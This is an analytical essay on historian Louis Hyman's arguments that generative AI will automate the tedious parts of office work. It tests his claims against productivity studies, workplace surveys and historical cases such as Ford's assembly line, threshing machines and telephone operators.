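# Louis Hyman on generative AI, ChatGPT and the future of white-collar work

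## Who Louis Hyman is and what he has written about AI

Louis Hyman is a historian of American labor and capitalism at Johns Hopkins University. Since 2023 he has written and spoken about how generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) will affect white-collar work. He is mostly optimistic. He thinks the software will take over the dull parts of office jobs and people will keep those jobs, though by 2026 he had added some significant exceptions.

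Hyman is interested in large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and so can write text on request. They also learn from a great deal of computer code, which is why they can write programs too. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model. An accounts clerk with two spreadsheets of invoices, for example, can ask in plain English which invoices appear in the first but not the second, and the model will write a short program that finds them. Hyman is much more interested in this ability to write programs than in the letters and reports that ChatGPT can draft.

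### *Temp* and the history of insecure work

Hyman came to AI through his work on temporary labor. In 2018, while teaching at Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, he published *Temp: How American Work, American Business, and the American Dream Became Temporary*. *Temp* traces the "gig economy", in which people live from one short job to the next without a permanent employer, to business practices that began decades before smartphone platforms such as Uber. Commentators at the time tended to blame the platforms. After the Second World War, staffing agencies such as Manpower showed companies that they could rent office workers for a few days or weeks, and management consultants later urged executives to keep their permanent staff as small as possible. American business had therefore made a great deal of work insecure before the platforms arrived. Hyman gave a talk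 on this history at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, in December 2018.

If the book is right, technology alone cannot explain why work became insecure. A typist at a rented desk and a typist with a pension used the same typewriter, but their employers had made different decisions. Hyman uses the same reasoning in everything he has since written about AI. It does not by itself support optimism, because if employers' decisions determine what happens to workers, jobs can get worse even when the tool is very good.

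### The essay of April 2023

Hyman was at first dismissive of ChatGPT. When he asked it what caused the First World War, it gave a superficial answer in mediocre prose. *How ChatGPT can help make us human again* (2023), a short piece for the New York Times opinion newsletter, describes how he changed his mind. At Cornell he taught a class on quantitative methods in history, in which students analyzed data sets with the programming language Python. The coding was laborious and took time away from the historical questions. When he tried using ChatGPT for it, work that had taken weeks of class time took, by his estimate, a day or two. This is one teacher's impression of one course, but it persuaded him that workers in sales, logistics, insurance, legal services and other office jobs could do the same.

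The newsletter introduced a longer essay by Hyman, *It’s Not the End of Work. It’s the End of Boring Work*, which the Times ran on the same day, 22 April 2023. The essay starts from what economists have called the productivity paradox since 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity is the amount that people produce in an hour of work, and most people would expect computers to have raised it sharply. Hyman gives the example of an employee who spends half an hour clumsily filling in a PDF form on a screen, when it would have taken a minute with a pencil. If enough of the day goes this way, a company can put a computer on every desk and get no more done than before.

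Hyman argues that offices have used computers as typewriters and calculators and have hardly used them to automate anything. Employees who wanted a task automated had to ask the I.T. department. Now they can ask ChatGPT for the code. Hyman calls this "everyday automation" and expects it to remove the boring parts of many white-collar jobs without eliminating the jobs. He wrote that companies are much harder to reorganize than software is to upgrade, and that real change "might take a generation or two".

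Hyman's earlier book, *Temp*, makes a weakness in the essay easier to see. He concedes that some shortsighted corporations would happily do the same work with fewer people, but offers only a "suspicion" that most successful businesses will prefer to have their workers solve harder problems. *Temp* is a history of successful businesses that found it profitable to treat their employees as a cost to be cut. Hyman argues that AI might change this because firms that promote their best automators will gain a competitive edge, but he gives no example of a company in which this has happened.

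### Debates, interviews and posts, 2025 and 2026

Hyman later moved to Johns Hopkins, where he used language models in his teaching. In a discussion for the American Historical Association, one speaker described how he had used them in a business history course to work with scans of old punch cards.

In the fall of 2025, Hyman publicly debated AI with Rama Chellappa, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist known for his work on computer vision. Hyman argued the hopeful side and turned his case into an essay the following spring. In it, he describes the debate as friendly, calls Chellappa an "AI legend", and says Chellappa is not responsible for Hyman's "half-baked ideas". He says only that Chellappa's position was "far more pessimistic". The essay therefore gives only Hyman's side of the debate, with later additions, since he consulted some of his farm employment figures in April 2026.

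In January 2026 he also discussed AI with other historians on a panel about the history classroom, *Rewriting the Past?* (2026), at the association's annual meeting in Chicago. The panel's abstract describes wider access to archives as a benefit and "just-press-play" uses of AI as a risk. Hopkins at Home's *AI in the Classroom*, a panel for Johns Hopkins alumni, covered the skills students will need and the effect of AI on their careers.

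That second subject became more pressing in the spring of 2026, when Johns Hopkins interviewed Hyman and Angus Burgin, a fellow historian of political economy. The interview compared current anxiety about AI with earlier alarm about the assembly line, the railroad, the car and the internet. Such comparisons usually reassure people, and Hyman mostly uses them that way. But in 2026 he also warned that AI may now displace college graduates, although in the 2023 essay he had expected their jobs to improve.

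In April 2026 Hyman published a run of mostly practical posts on Computational History, a Substack newsletter he shares with Jo Guldi of Emory University and several other historians. The first, dated 15 April, explains why he trusts students to make the right choice about AI. *Python for Reading* (2026), published a week later, answers the objection that people cannot judge code they did not write. In graduate school, Hyman failed a German exam after years of lessons, then passed the French one after about six weeks with a textbook that taught only reading. He argues that Python is also far easier to read than to write, so with a little training anyone can follow what an AI-written program does and spot its gaps. The analogy is fair, but Hyman can write Python, and a reader who has never programmed may find the gaps harder to see than he does.

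In *On The Virtue of Small AI* (27 April 2026), Hyman recommends free models that run on the user's own computer. He often finds that older and smaller models do better than the newest large ones on single steps in a project, such as correcting the text of a scanned document. In the undated *Cheap Code*, he describes having AI write a throwaway program to analyze a 900-page probate inventory of a New Orleans slaveholder's estate. Within an afternoon, he knew how much of the man's wealth lay in enslaved people. The job would have taken months by hand, and he says he would probably never have done it.

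On 15 and 16 October 2026, Johns Hopkins and the American Historical Association held a larger event, a conference in Baltimore on what AI can do for historical research and where it falls short. The website of the *AI and History Conference 2026* gave Hyman's university address for questions, and in-person places ran out well before the date. Two weeks before the conference, Guldi (2026), in *How AI Saved One Professor from Drudgery*, had returned to the complaint Hyman began with, but about a much bigger task than his PDF form. She wrote that she can lose eighty hours before she teaches a single class to Canvas, the system her university uses to post readings, assignments and deadlines.

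### The two questions of 2026

*Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!* (2026) grew out of the Chellappa debate, appeared on 29 April, and is the broadest statement of Hyman's views. The title refers to an old idea about economic history. Fordism is mass production in expensive factories, and post-Fordism is the flexible production for small markets that is supposed to follow it. Hyman thinks that history can help answer two questions about AI: whether it complements or substitutes for labor, and whether a few will control it or many will have access to it.

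His answer to the first depends on seeing a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over while the rest remain. The phrase is from 2026, but Hyman already had the idea in 2023, when he imagined a clerk at a medical supply company. The clerk spends part of the day tracking orders and deliveries on a spreadsheet, which AI-written code can do, and part finding out where a missing batch of medicine went and why, which may take real ingenuity. Hyman expects the clerk to have more time for the missing medicine, whereas anyone who thinks of the clerk as a person who updates spreadsheets will conclude that the job is finished. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) likewise suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

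The bundle does not determine how many clerks the company will want. A technology is a complement to labor if it raises the demand for workers, and a substitute if it lowers it. Hyman combines demand with productivity when he asks whether AI will increase "demand for and the productivity of workers", but the two can move in opposite directions. If software lets ten clerks each track 200 orders a week instead of 100, their productivity doubles. If the company still has 1,000 orders a week, five clerks can do the work, and the software is a substitute. If faster service raises orders above 2,000, the company needs an eleventh clerk, and the software is a complement. Between those figures, the company can keep all ten only if it finds them something else worth doing.

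Hyman is confident that the extra work will come, either as more orders or as better tasks for existing employees, so he calls AI a complement for most occupations. The exception is coders, who he says will lose their jobs. He expects demand for computer scientists to rise, because writing code is only one of their tasks. His tone has also changed since 2023, when he allowed a generation or two for offices to reorganize. He now writes that the digital age "is now here".

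On the second question, he sides with the many. He points to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and to the falling price of the chips they need, and concludes that AI will be a "great equalizer". This argument was new for him, as his 2023 essay was about life inside the office and barely touched on who would own the machines.

Hyman's case rests on three claims. The first is that AI can take over the tedious tasks in office work while people keep their jobs and move on to harder, better-paid problems. The second is that better tools, from the thresher to the assembly line, have generally raised the demand for labor, and that the large gains came when people reorganized work around the tools, which offices never properly did with the computer. The third is that AI can spread economic power, because ordinary people will be able to run it on their own machines.

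## How AI is supposed to remove the tedious part of office work

Suppose that Hyman's clerk at the medical supply company spends every morning comparing a spreadsheet of orders with a spreadsheet of deliveries. To automate the job, she asks a language model in plain English to write a short program that matches the two lists by order number and shows every order that has not arrived in full. She runs the program on that morning's lists and within seconds has perhaps a dozen orders that need attention. She checks a few against the original records, and if they are right, she spends the rest of the morning finding out what happened to the missing boxes. The next day she can run the same program on new lists without going back to the model.

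Hyman thinks anyone can learn this kind of everyday automation with a little training. He imagines an employee who spends five hours a day on a report that a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, could produce in five seconds. For bigger jobs, he recommends breaking the work into small steps, as Ford's engineers did with the Model T, and automating each one.

### Hyman's research pipeline

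Hyman uses AI this way himself. He often pulls names, places and values out of scanned historical documents, and he used to do this by sending each document to an OpenAI model and asking for everything at once. In *On The Virtue of Small AI* he describes splitting the job among several models. One turns each page image into text, another corrects misread letters, a third picks out the names, and a fourth cleans up the results so that a program can read them. A larger model then checks the output, and Hyman checks a sample himself. He finds this cheaper and more accurate than the single request. It probably also helps that he can look at the text between steps to see where a mistake came in.

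How accurate the text has to be depends on what it is for. Backer and Hyman (2025), in *Bootstrapping AI*, compared several ways of correcting scanned text and measured how each affected later research tasks. They found that standard accuracy scores often understated the benefit to historians. A simple count of wrong letters, for example, gives a mistake in "the" the same weight as one in a surname, which makes little sense if the historian is counting families. Similarly, the clerk needs the order numbers to be right but can tolerate a misspelled street name.

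### Why code matters more to him than prose

Some of the programs that won Hyman over to ChatGPT were ones he had not known how to write. He argues that most office jobs consist of manipulating data, which is what such programs do.

The probate inventory in *Cheap Code* suggests a further reason to use code. Hyman had ChatGPT read the scanned pages and then had Claude, Anthropic's model, write a program to add up the entries. When he tried the same thing in NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents, some of the results were wrong and he could not reproduce them. He advises doing all counting with code. A program that adds up a column gives the same total every time, and a colleague can rerun it. Someone has to read each new AI-written letter before it goes out, but the clerk can test her program carefully once and then use it every morning, as long as the format of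 the lists stays the same.

Programs like these used to cost too much to write for one person's needs, and an I.T. department was unlikely to prioritize a chore that only one clerk had to do. Reading the 900 pages cost Hyman about the price of lunch, and writing the software took about half an hour. The historian Dan Cohen remembers that twenty years ago a reviewer of his book *Digital History* worried about the expense of anything that involved programmers. Cohen now considers such software orders of magnitude easier to produce.

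### Judging code that somebody else wrote

In *Python for Reading*, Hyman compares reading code to reading French to reassure people like the clerk, who could not have written her program herself. He accepts that people who write a language understand it better, but he thinks those who only read it still understand something. He also thinks remembering exact syntax matters much less now than grasping a few general ideas, such as how to divide a program into self-contained parts.

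For small programs this is a good answer. In *Vibing Digital History*, Heppler (2026) describes a map that Claude made in fifteen minutes without his input. He does not think it matters much that he did not write the code, because it was short enough for him to see what it did and the model had documented it well. He would be far more careful with software for a bank, but the clerk's program is much closer to the map.

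Reading the program is less useful when the fault lies in the data. Suppose the warehouse has entered one delivery twice. An instruction to add up the boxes delivered for each order looks sensible, but it will count those boxes twice, so an order will appear complete when only half of it arrived. The missing medicine won't be on the clerk's list of exceptions. She could miss the mistake when reading the program, but she would find it by running the program on an old set of lists for which she already knew the right answers, provided that those lists contained a duplicate.

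Hyman's practice is better than his argument here, because he tests the results. The probate inventory has a running total on every page, so Hyman had the program compare its sums with those totals, and it found only minor discrepancies. That is much stronger evidence than a careful reading of the code. But the totals would agree even if the model had listed a house as land, and Hyman wanted to know how the estate was divided between kinds of property. To catch that kind of error, he has to look at the entries themselves. Few order lists, moreover, come with an independently calculated total.

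Other people's experience also suggests that whoever reads an AI's work needs to know a fair amount. When Blevins (2026), in *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research*, first told Anthropic's coding agent to extract data from a folder of transit tables, it "failed miserably". He could see why, because he knew that a model that could interpret page layout would do better than the method the agent kept trying. John Ladd, interviewed in Princeton CDH's *Human and Machine Intelligence in Networks of Early Modern Print*, says that AI makes building a tool less intimidating but that people still need to learn how code works. Even the software developer Armin Ronacher, in a passage quoted in Digital Humanities Now's *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), recalls spending two months building tools with Claude, including some that he never used or that did not work as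 he had expected.

### The MIT writing experiment

Hyman's main evidence in 2023 that ChatGPT would make work more pleasant was an experiment on writing prose, the use he valued less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 444 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, for a fee and a bonus that depended on quality. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had a similar amount of extra work. Experienced people in the same occupations then graded the writing from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

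On the second task, the ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on average and the others took 27. The ChatGPT group also earned an average grade of about 4.5, compared with 3.8 for the others, and enjoyed the task more, by 0.4 standard deviations. In the version that Noy and Zhang published in *Science* that July, with 453 participants, ChatGPT cut the time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. People who had done badly on the first task improved most, while those who had done well kept their high grades and finished sooner.

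Hyman thought the low scorers were people with weak writing skills "but perhaps with good ideas". Noy and Zhang tested this and found no clear support for it. People whose writing was poor compared with their other skills did not gain notably more than others.

The way the participants saved time is a bigger problem for Hyman. Sixty-eight percent of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer unedited, and the group's work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. In the later version more people reported editing, but Noy and Zhang judged most of the changes superficial. ChatGPT was mostly doing the task for the participants, who had no harder problem to move on to and could simply stop. Noy and Zhang expected people to matter more in real jobs, where instructions are vaguer and local knowledge is important. Two weeks later, most participants who found ChatGPT useless at work said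 this was because it did not know their customers or their company's products. That fits Hyman's view that finding the missing medicine will remain the clerk's job.

The extra enjoyment is hard to interpret. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, argues in *In Praise of Boring AI* that people were happier because a lot of work is boring and AI did the boring part fast. But about 70 percent of the group had never used ChatGPT before, and many wrote that they had enjoyed discovering it. The experiment ran in January and February 2023 on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Studies of actual workplaces are needed to find out whether the enjoyment lasts and who gets the saved time when there is a boss.

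### Hours saved at work

For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed more than 20,000 American workers that summer. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week, while 55 percent did not use it regularly. Nine percent reported saving eight hours or more and accounted for over half of the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates from a non-random online panel, but the differences between groups are large. Fifty-nine percent of workers with graduate degrees reported saving at least an hour, compared with 20 percent of high school graduates.

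In the MIT experiment, ChatGPT narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers, but all the participants had been to college, and half of them received the tool along with instructions. Across the whole workforce, the people who save time are mostly those who were already doing well, and a clerk with a high school diploma is among the workers least likely to have benefited so far. Training may help, as Hyman expects. Among AI users, 83 percent of those whose employers had formally trained them saved at least an hour, compared with 67 percent of the rest, although employers may also choose to train the people with most to gain. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) likewise concludes from experimental studies that the gains depend on users' expertise and their ability to evaluate the software's output.

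Most people also seem to use AI for things other than everyday automation. In Census Bureau figures reported in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), 37 percent used it to search for information, 32 percent to draft text, and 27 percent for administrative tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) analyzed over half a million messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Office workers have mainly adopted the uses that impressed Hyman least, though counting messages probably understates automation, since a clerk can get a program from one conversation and then run it for months.

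### What happens to the saved time

Scientists come closest to what Hyman hoped for. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that the scientists they surveyed saved nearly seven hours a week and put most of that time back into research. But later stages, such as physical experiments, did not speed up to match. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41 percent of the 637 respondents had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues also report a drift toward safer questions, whereas Hyman expected people to take on harder ones. Many of the authors work for Google, which sells AI, and the online panels may have included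 too many frequent AI users.

The clerk could face the same kind of bottleneck. If her program finds thirty missing deliveries where she used to find ten, and each still takes an hour on the phone, she will have more of the interesting work than she can do.

Employees may fill the time AI saves before anyone decides how to use it. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025, observing it two days a week and conducting more than 40 interviews. The company did not require anyone to use AI. Employees who used it worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into lunch and the evening. Product managers and designers began to write code, much as Hyman recommends. Engineers then had to review the code, coach the colleagues who had written it and finish what they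 had left incomplete, so engineers took on part of the checking that Hyman expects of the person who asked for the program.

Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for Berkeley's business school, that people spoke of momentum when describing moments of using AI, but of feeling busier and more stretched when looking back on their work as a whole. So an employee can enjoy each task more and still have a worse week, and a questionnaire completed straight after one task, like the one in the MIT experiment, cannot detect that. Ye's study covered a single technology company, which may be unusual, and had no comparison group without AI.

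The broader surveys point to more pressure, though less clearly. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 percent of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer now expected more of them, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46 percent of AI users said the same in a poll for Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software. ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) bases its finding on data from the company's own monitoring software, but people with long days may have more reason to use AI. Some workers do keep the time they save for themselves. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (2026) describes Zoom research in which people used that time for errands and exercise.

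It is less clear whether the work has become more interesting. In a Gallup survey described in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort. If many of them had exchanged dull tasks for hard problems, more would presumably have reported a change. Merchant (2026) goes much further in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* and argues that AI is mostly making workers miserable. He relies on a report by Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, which found growing hostility to AI. Some of that hostility is directed at bosses who push the software on their staff, and it does not show that the tasks have become duller.

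### Frey on busywork

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, thinks tedious work often moves to someone who does it without pay. Frey (2026), in *This Is Why You’re Drowning in Busywork*, compares AI to the washing machine. In the nineteenth century many families paid a laundress. After the machine replaced her, her former customers did the washing themselves, more often and to a higher standard. He expects AI to have the same effect on accountants, lawyers and other professionals as people do their own taxes and contest their own bills. Nobody counts those hours, so measured productivity can rise while people feel overburdened.

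Frey admits that the customers get something valuable. One family used Claude to find errors in a hospital bill and cut it from $195,000 to under $33,000. They might never have hired an expert to do this. He worries more about the many small jobs that seem free because people who save a fee overlook the evening they spent on the work. He also points out that a professional knows which questions to ask.

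His essay is about households, but everyday automation is also self-service. The clerk takes on a job that used to belong to the I.T. department, on top of her own. This may well be worthwhile, since the department would probably never have got around to her spreadsheet. But a specialist writing that program would probably have asked whether the warehouse ever enters a delivery twice, and now the clerk has to think of that herself.

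## What he draws from the assembly line, the thresher and the office computer

Hyman bases his confidence that clerks will keep their jobs mostly on history, and he cites the same few cases whenever he discusses AI. He treats the office computer as a wasted technology, and the steam engine, the assembly line and the threshing machine as technologies that made workers better off.

### The office computer

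In 2023 Hyman wrote that the trillions of dollars spent on computers had done "almost nothing" for the world's productivity. He blames this productivity paradox on offices that used computers only for typing and sums. In *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!* he also says that economic inequality has worsened since about 1970 because people used computers as "glorified typewriters".

Solow made his remark in 1987, before productivity growth in the United States sped up. Between about 1995 and 2004, output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades. Economists usually trace much of this to the companies that made computers and chips, and to retailers and wholesalers that rebuilt their ordering and warehousing around them. Growth has mostly been slow since, so Hyman has a point. But his "almost nothing" leaves out a decade in which some large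 companies reorganized their work around computers, which he says offices never did. The retailers' gains would support his argument, because they came from reorganizing.

Using a computer as a typewriter also changed who had a job. According to *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024), secretaries, typists and similar front-office staff fell from 5.8 percent of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent by 2024. The share of billing, financial and information-processing clerks fell from 2 percent to 1.1 percent. Managers who type their own letters and keep their own calendars, the kind of self-service Frey describes, need fewer secretaries. The country added four million managers between 2013 and 2023, although some of them are probably office supervisors with a new title. About two-thirds of people in management and business jobs have a four-year degree,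 compared with less than a third in sales and administrative support, so probably few secretaries could move into those jobs.

This is a problem for Hyman's argument about the bundle of tasks. Secretaries typed and filed, but they also answered the phone, dealt with visitors and knew how the office worked. If his reasoning always held, software that took over the typing would have left them with better jobs. Judging by the numbers, employers often gave the secretaries' remaining tasks to other people.

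His explanation of inequality has a similar gap. Slow productivity growth can explain why average incomes rose slowly, but not why so much of the increase went to people at the top. If computers reduced demand for clerks while raising it for managers, automating office work may have increased inequality, which is close to the opposite of what Hyman says.

### Steam engines and the assembly line

Hyman is more convincing when he argues that the big industrial gains came from reorganizing work. He points out that a steam engine would have been useless to textile manufacturers if their workers had stayed scattered across the countryside, and that conveyor belts were not new when Ford adopted them.

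Electricity fits this pattern. As Deming and colleagues explain, a steam-powered factory had to crowd its machines around a heavy central driveshaft, while an electric one could spread them out in the order of production. Yet in the early 1920s, about forty years after Edison's light bulb, only half of American factory capacity ran on electricity. Economists call the result a J-curve, in which productivity growth is slow at first, while companies pay for the changes that make a new technology useful, and picks up later. The same delay may explain part of the computer's poor record. If offices were slow to reorganize, as factories had been, Hyman need not suppose that they misunderstood what a computer was for.

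The American telephone company AT&T took even longer, needing nearly a century to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, the economists Feigenbaum and Gross explain that nearly everything else in the business depended on how the operators worked, and the company could begin replacing them only after it had adapted both itself and the machinery. This supports Hyman's view that companies are harder to change than tools. It also suggests that a clerk may find even a simple task difficult to automate if several other departments rely on how she does it.

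His figures for the assembly line are less reliable. He writes that it cut the time to assemble a car from 12 and a half hours to about 30 minutes, "with no other change in technology". The usual figure for the improved line is 93 minutes, and the technology did change. An archived Ford history, *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant*, describes the first attempt in October 1913, when a winch dragged each chassis past 140 assemblers and the time fell to 5 hours and 50 minutes. Ford then installed a powered conveyor and cut the time to 93 minutes in 1914.

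The figures of 12 and a half hours and 93 minutes are amounts of labor, which The Henry Ford's *Car Body Assembly Line at Ford's Highland Park Plant, circa 1914* gives in man-hours. Cars came off the line much faster than one every 93 minutes. The same museum's *Ford Model T Assembly Line, Highland Park Plant, 1914* records that three lines together produced more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours. That output takes about 230 people at 93 minutes of labor per chassis, and would have taken nearly 1,900 at 12 and a half hours.

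Hyman says the assembly line did not reduce the demand for workers, because it made cars cheaper and people bought more of them. As with the ten clerks and their orders, output has to rise to keep the same number of assemblers busy. At 93 minutes per car, labor falls to an eighth, so output has to rise eightfold. At Hyman's figure of 30 minutes, it would have to rise 25-fold.

Ford's output did not rise nearly that fast at first. detroit.wiki's *Moving Assembly Line at Highland Park* gives about 82,000 vehicles in 1912 and over 250,000 in 1914, roughly three times as many. The 1912 cars would have needed about a million hours of assembly by the old method, while 250,000 cars needed fewer than 400,000 hours at 93 minutes each and would have needed only 125,000 at 30 minutes each. To bring assembly hours back to the 1912 level at 93 minutes per car, Ford had to make eight times as many cars,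 or about 660,000 a year, which it passed before the end of the decade. At 30 minutes per car, it would have had to make 25 times as many, or about two million, which it approached only at the Model T's peak in 1923. By exaggerating how much labor the line saved, Hyman makes his own claim about jobs harder to defend.

The claim is still broadly right about cars. Assembly was only one part of making a car, and more cars meant more work in foundries, dealerships and repair shops. But this happened because millions of people wanted a car and could not yet afford one. The clerk's company, by contrast, sells medicine, and the cost of tracking orders is probably a small part of the price, so customers would have little reason to buy much more even if tracking became free. Hyman's case for her therefore has to rest on the other tasks in her job.

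The assembly line didn't automatically raise wages either. The Henry Ford's *K-12 Research Guide* says that Ford's workers disliked the new line. In January 1914, largely because so many men were quitting, the company announced the Five Dollar Day, which roughly doubled the pay of those who qualified. Hyman adds that workers "eventually" won higher wages through unionization. Unionization at Ford took until 1941.

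He also uses Ford in two ways that are hard to combine. In the 2023 essay, Hyman tells employees to copy Ford's engineers and build their own "assembly lines of data", then predicts that everyday automation will be "the undoing of Henry Ford", whose system paid better but treated people like machines. The two fit together if clerks, like Ford's engineers, decide how to divide up the work and software does the repetitive tasks, as the assemblers did. That would be a real improvement on the factory. But Ford needed far fewer engineers than assemblers, and Hyman does not explain why an office would need every clerk to become an engineer.

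### The thresher

Threshing means beating grain loose from its husks. Hyman writes mainly about the American Midwest, where machines took over the most exhausting part of the harvest and let farmers cultivate more land. People who left farming found work on the railroads and saw this as a liberation, while those who stayed had plenty of other work to do. Hyman writes that the mistake "then and now" is to think that farmers were only threshers.

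In England, many of the people who threshed were hired laborers with no land. They had little other work in winter, and threshing had provided up to half of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, report that a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. Winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, while summer unemployment did not differ.

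In August 1830 laborers in Kent began the Swing Riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, and in the second half of that year rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions abroad contributed to the unrest.

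To find out how much the machines contributed to the riots, Caprettini and Voth searched old newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them and combined these with agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with threshing machines and 13.6 percent of those without. Parishes with machines might have been restless for other reasons, so Caprettini and Voth also compared soil. The share of heavy clay in a parish helps to predict how much wheat its farmers grew, and wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots. This is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the unrest, provided that wheat-growing parishes were not more prone to riot for some other reason. The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate based on soil is more than fifteen times the one from the simple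 comparison, though part of the gap may arise because newspaper advertisements must have missed many machines.

Hyman's account does fit one of their results. Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, presumably because laborers there could leave for other work. The machines led to more unrest where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families had grazed animals and gathered fuel. So the bundle protected people who owned a farm or lived near a factory, but did much less for landless laborers in winter.

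Over the long run, even the American example shows workers leaving farming more than it shows farm work improving. More than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm laborers in 1880, and only about 3 percent were by 1970. Farmers produced far more food, but, as Deming and colleagues point out, people need only so much of it. By Hyman's own definition, then, farm machinery as a whole was a substitute for farm labor, and demand in other industries gave the displaced workers jobs. The change also took about ninety years, long enough for much of it to happen as farmers retired and their children chose other work.

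### Telephone operators and the lump of labor

A closer precedent for office work is the telephone operator, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was among the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national network, and callers began to dial for themselves. The company usually converted a smaller city all at once.

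Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the different dates of these conversions to measure what happened to the women. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow the women from one census to the next, because many changed their names when they married and were hard to trace by ordinary methods. They compared operators in cities that switched to dialing with similar operators in cities that had not yet switched, and with other working women nearby.

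Ten years later, operators in the converted cities were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, but older women in particular tended to leave the workforce. Operating a switchboard had been one of the few jobs in which a woman could make a career, so losing it was serious for those who had wanted to stay.

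Younger women did much better. After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well, and others went into restaurant work, which often paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of a general drop in wages, though wage data for the period are limited. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which they interpret as businesses finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Great Depression.

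This is some of the best evidence against what economists call the lump of labor fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Hyman makes the same point when he says nobody in 1850 could have imagined a web designer. Benanav (2023), in *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT*, adds that about 60 percent of the job categories of the late 2010s did not exist in 1940. Past alarms have also been badly wrong. A commission set up by President Johnson in 1964 recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through a wave of automation that never came.

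But the fallacy is only about the amount of work. Someone can reject it and still expect the new jobs to pay less, take twenty years to arrive, or go to other people. The last of these happened to many of the operators, who did not recover even though the jobs did. Benanav's other argument, that few occupations disappeared in the twentieth century and most merely changed, has the same limit. His example is the longshoreman, who once loaded cargo by hand and now operates a crane. The occupation survived, but a port with cranes and containers needs far fewer longshoremen.

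Mechanical switching replaced operators but couldn't type, so the next generation could still become typists. A language model can draft letters, keep records and answer customers, so a young person who can't find work doing one of these may find that employers need fewer people for the others too. Feigenbaum and Gross note that AI might affect a larger share of employment than mechanical switching did, although they also think few jobs today are likely to disappear as abruptly.

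### Whether the tool still needs a person

Hyman's general reason for thinking that better tools raise pay is that "the tool, without the person, is useless". He says this is true of the most advanced AI, which can code or draw only what he imagines. That claim was already doubtful when he published it in April 2026. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer without waiting for instructions at each step.

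OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model for "tedious tasks like filling out online forms" and updating customer records. In 2023, Hyman's example of wasted time was filling in a PDF form. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task. A clerk with such an agent might be able to hand over the whole job instead of asking for a program, running it and checking the list each morning.

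An agent does not always need someone to imagine the result, either. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by asking it, in a single prompt, for the most impressive thing he could show his readers. It made a video with a twist ending, and he thought the video was expert work. Mollick had chosen the purpose and the audience, but the model came up with the idea. He also found areas where it was much worse than people, and he points out that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

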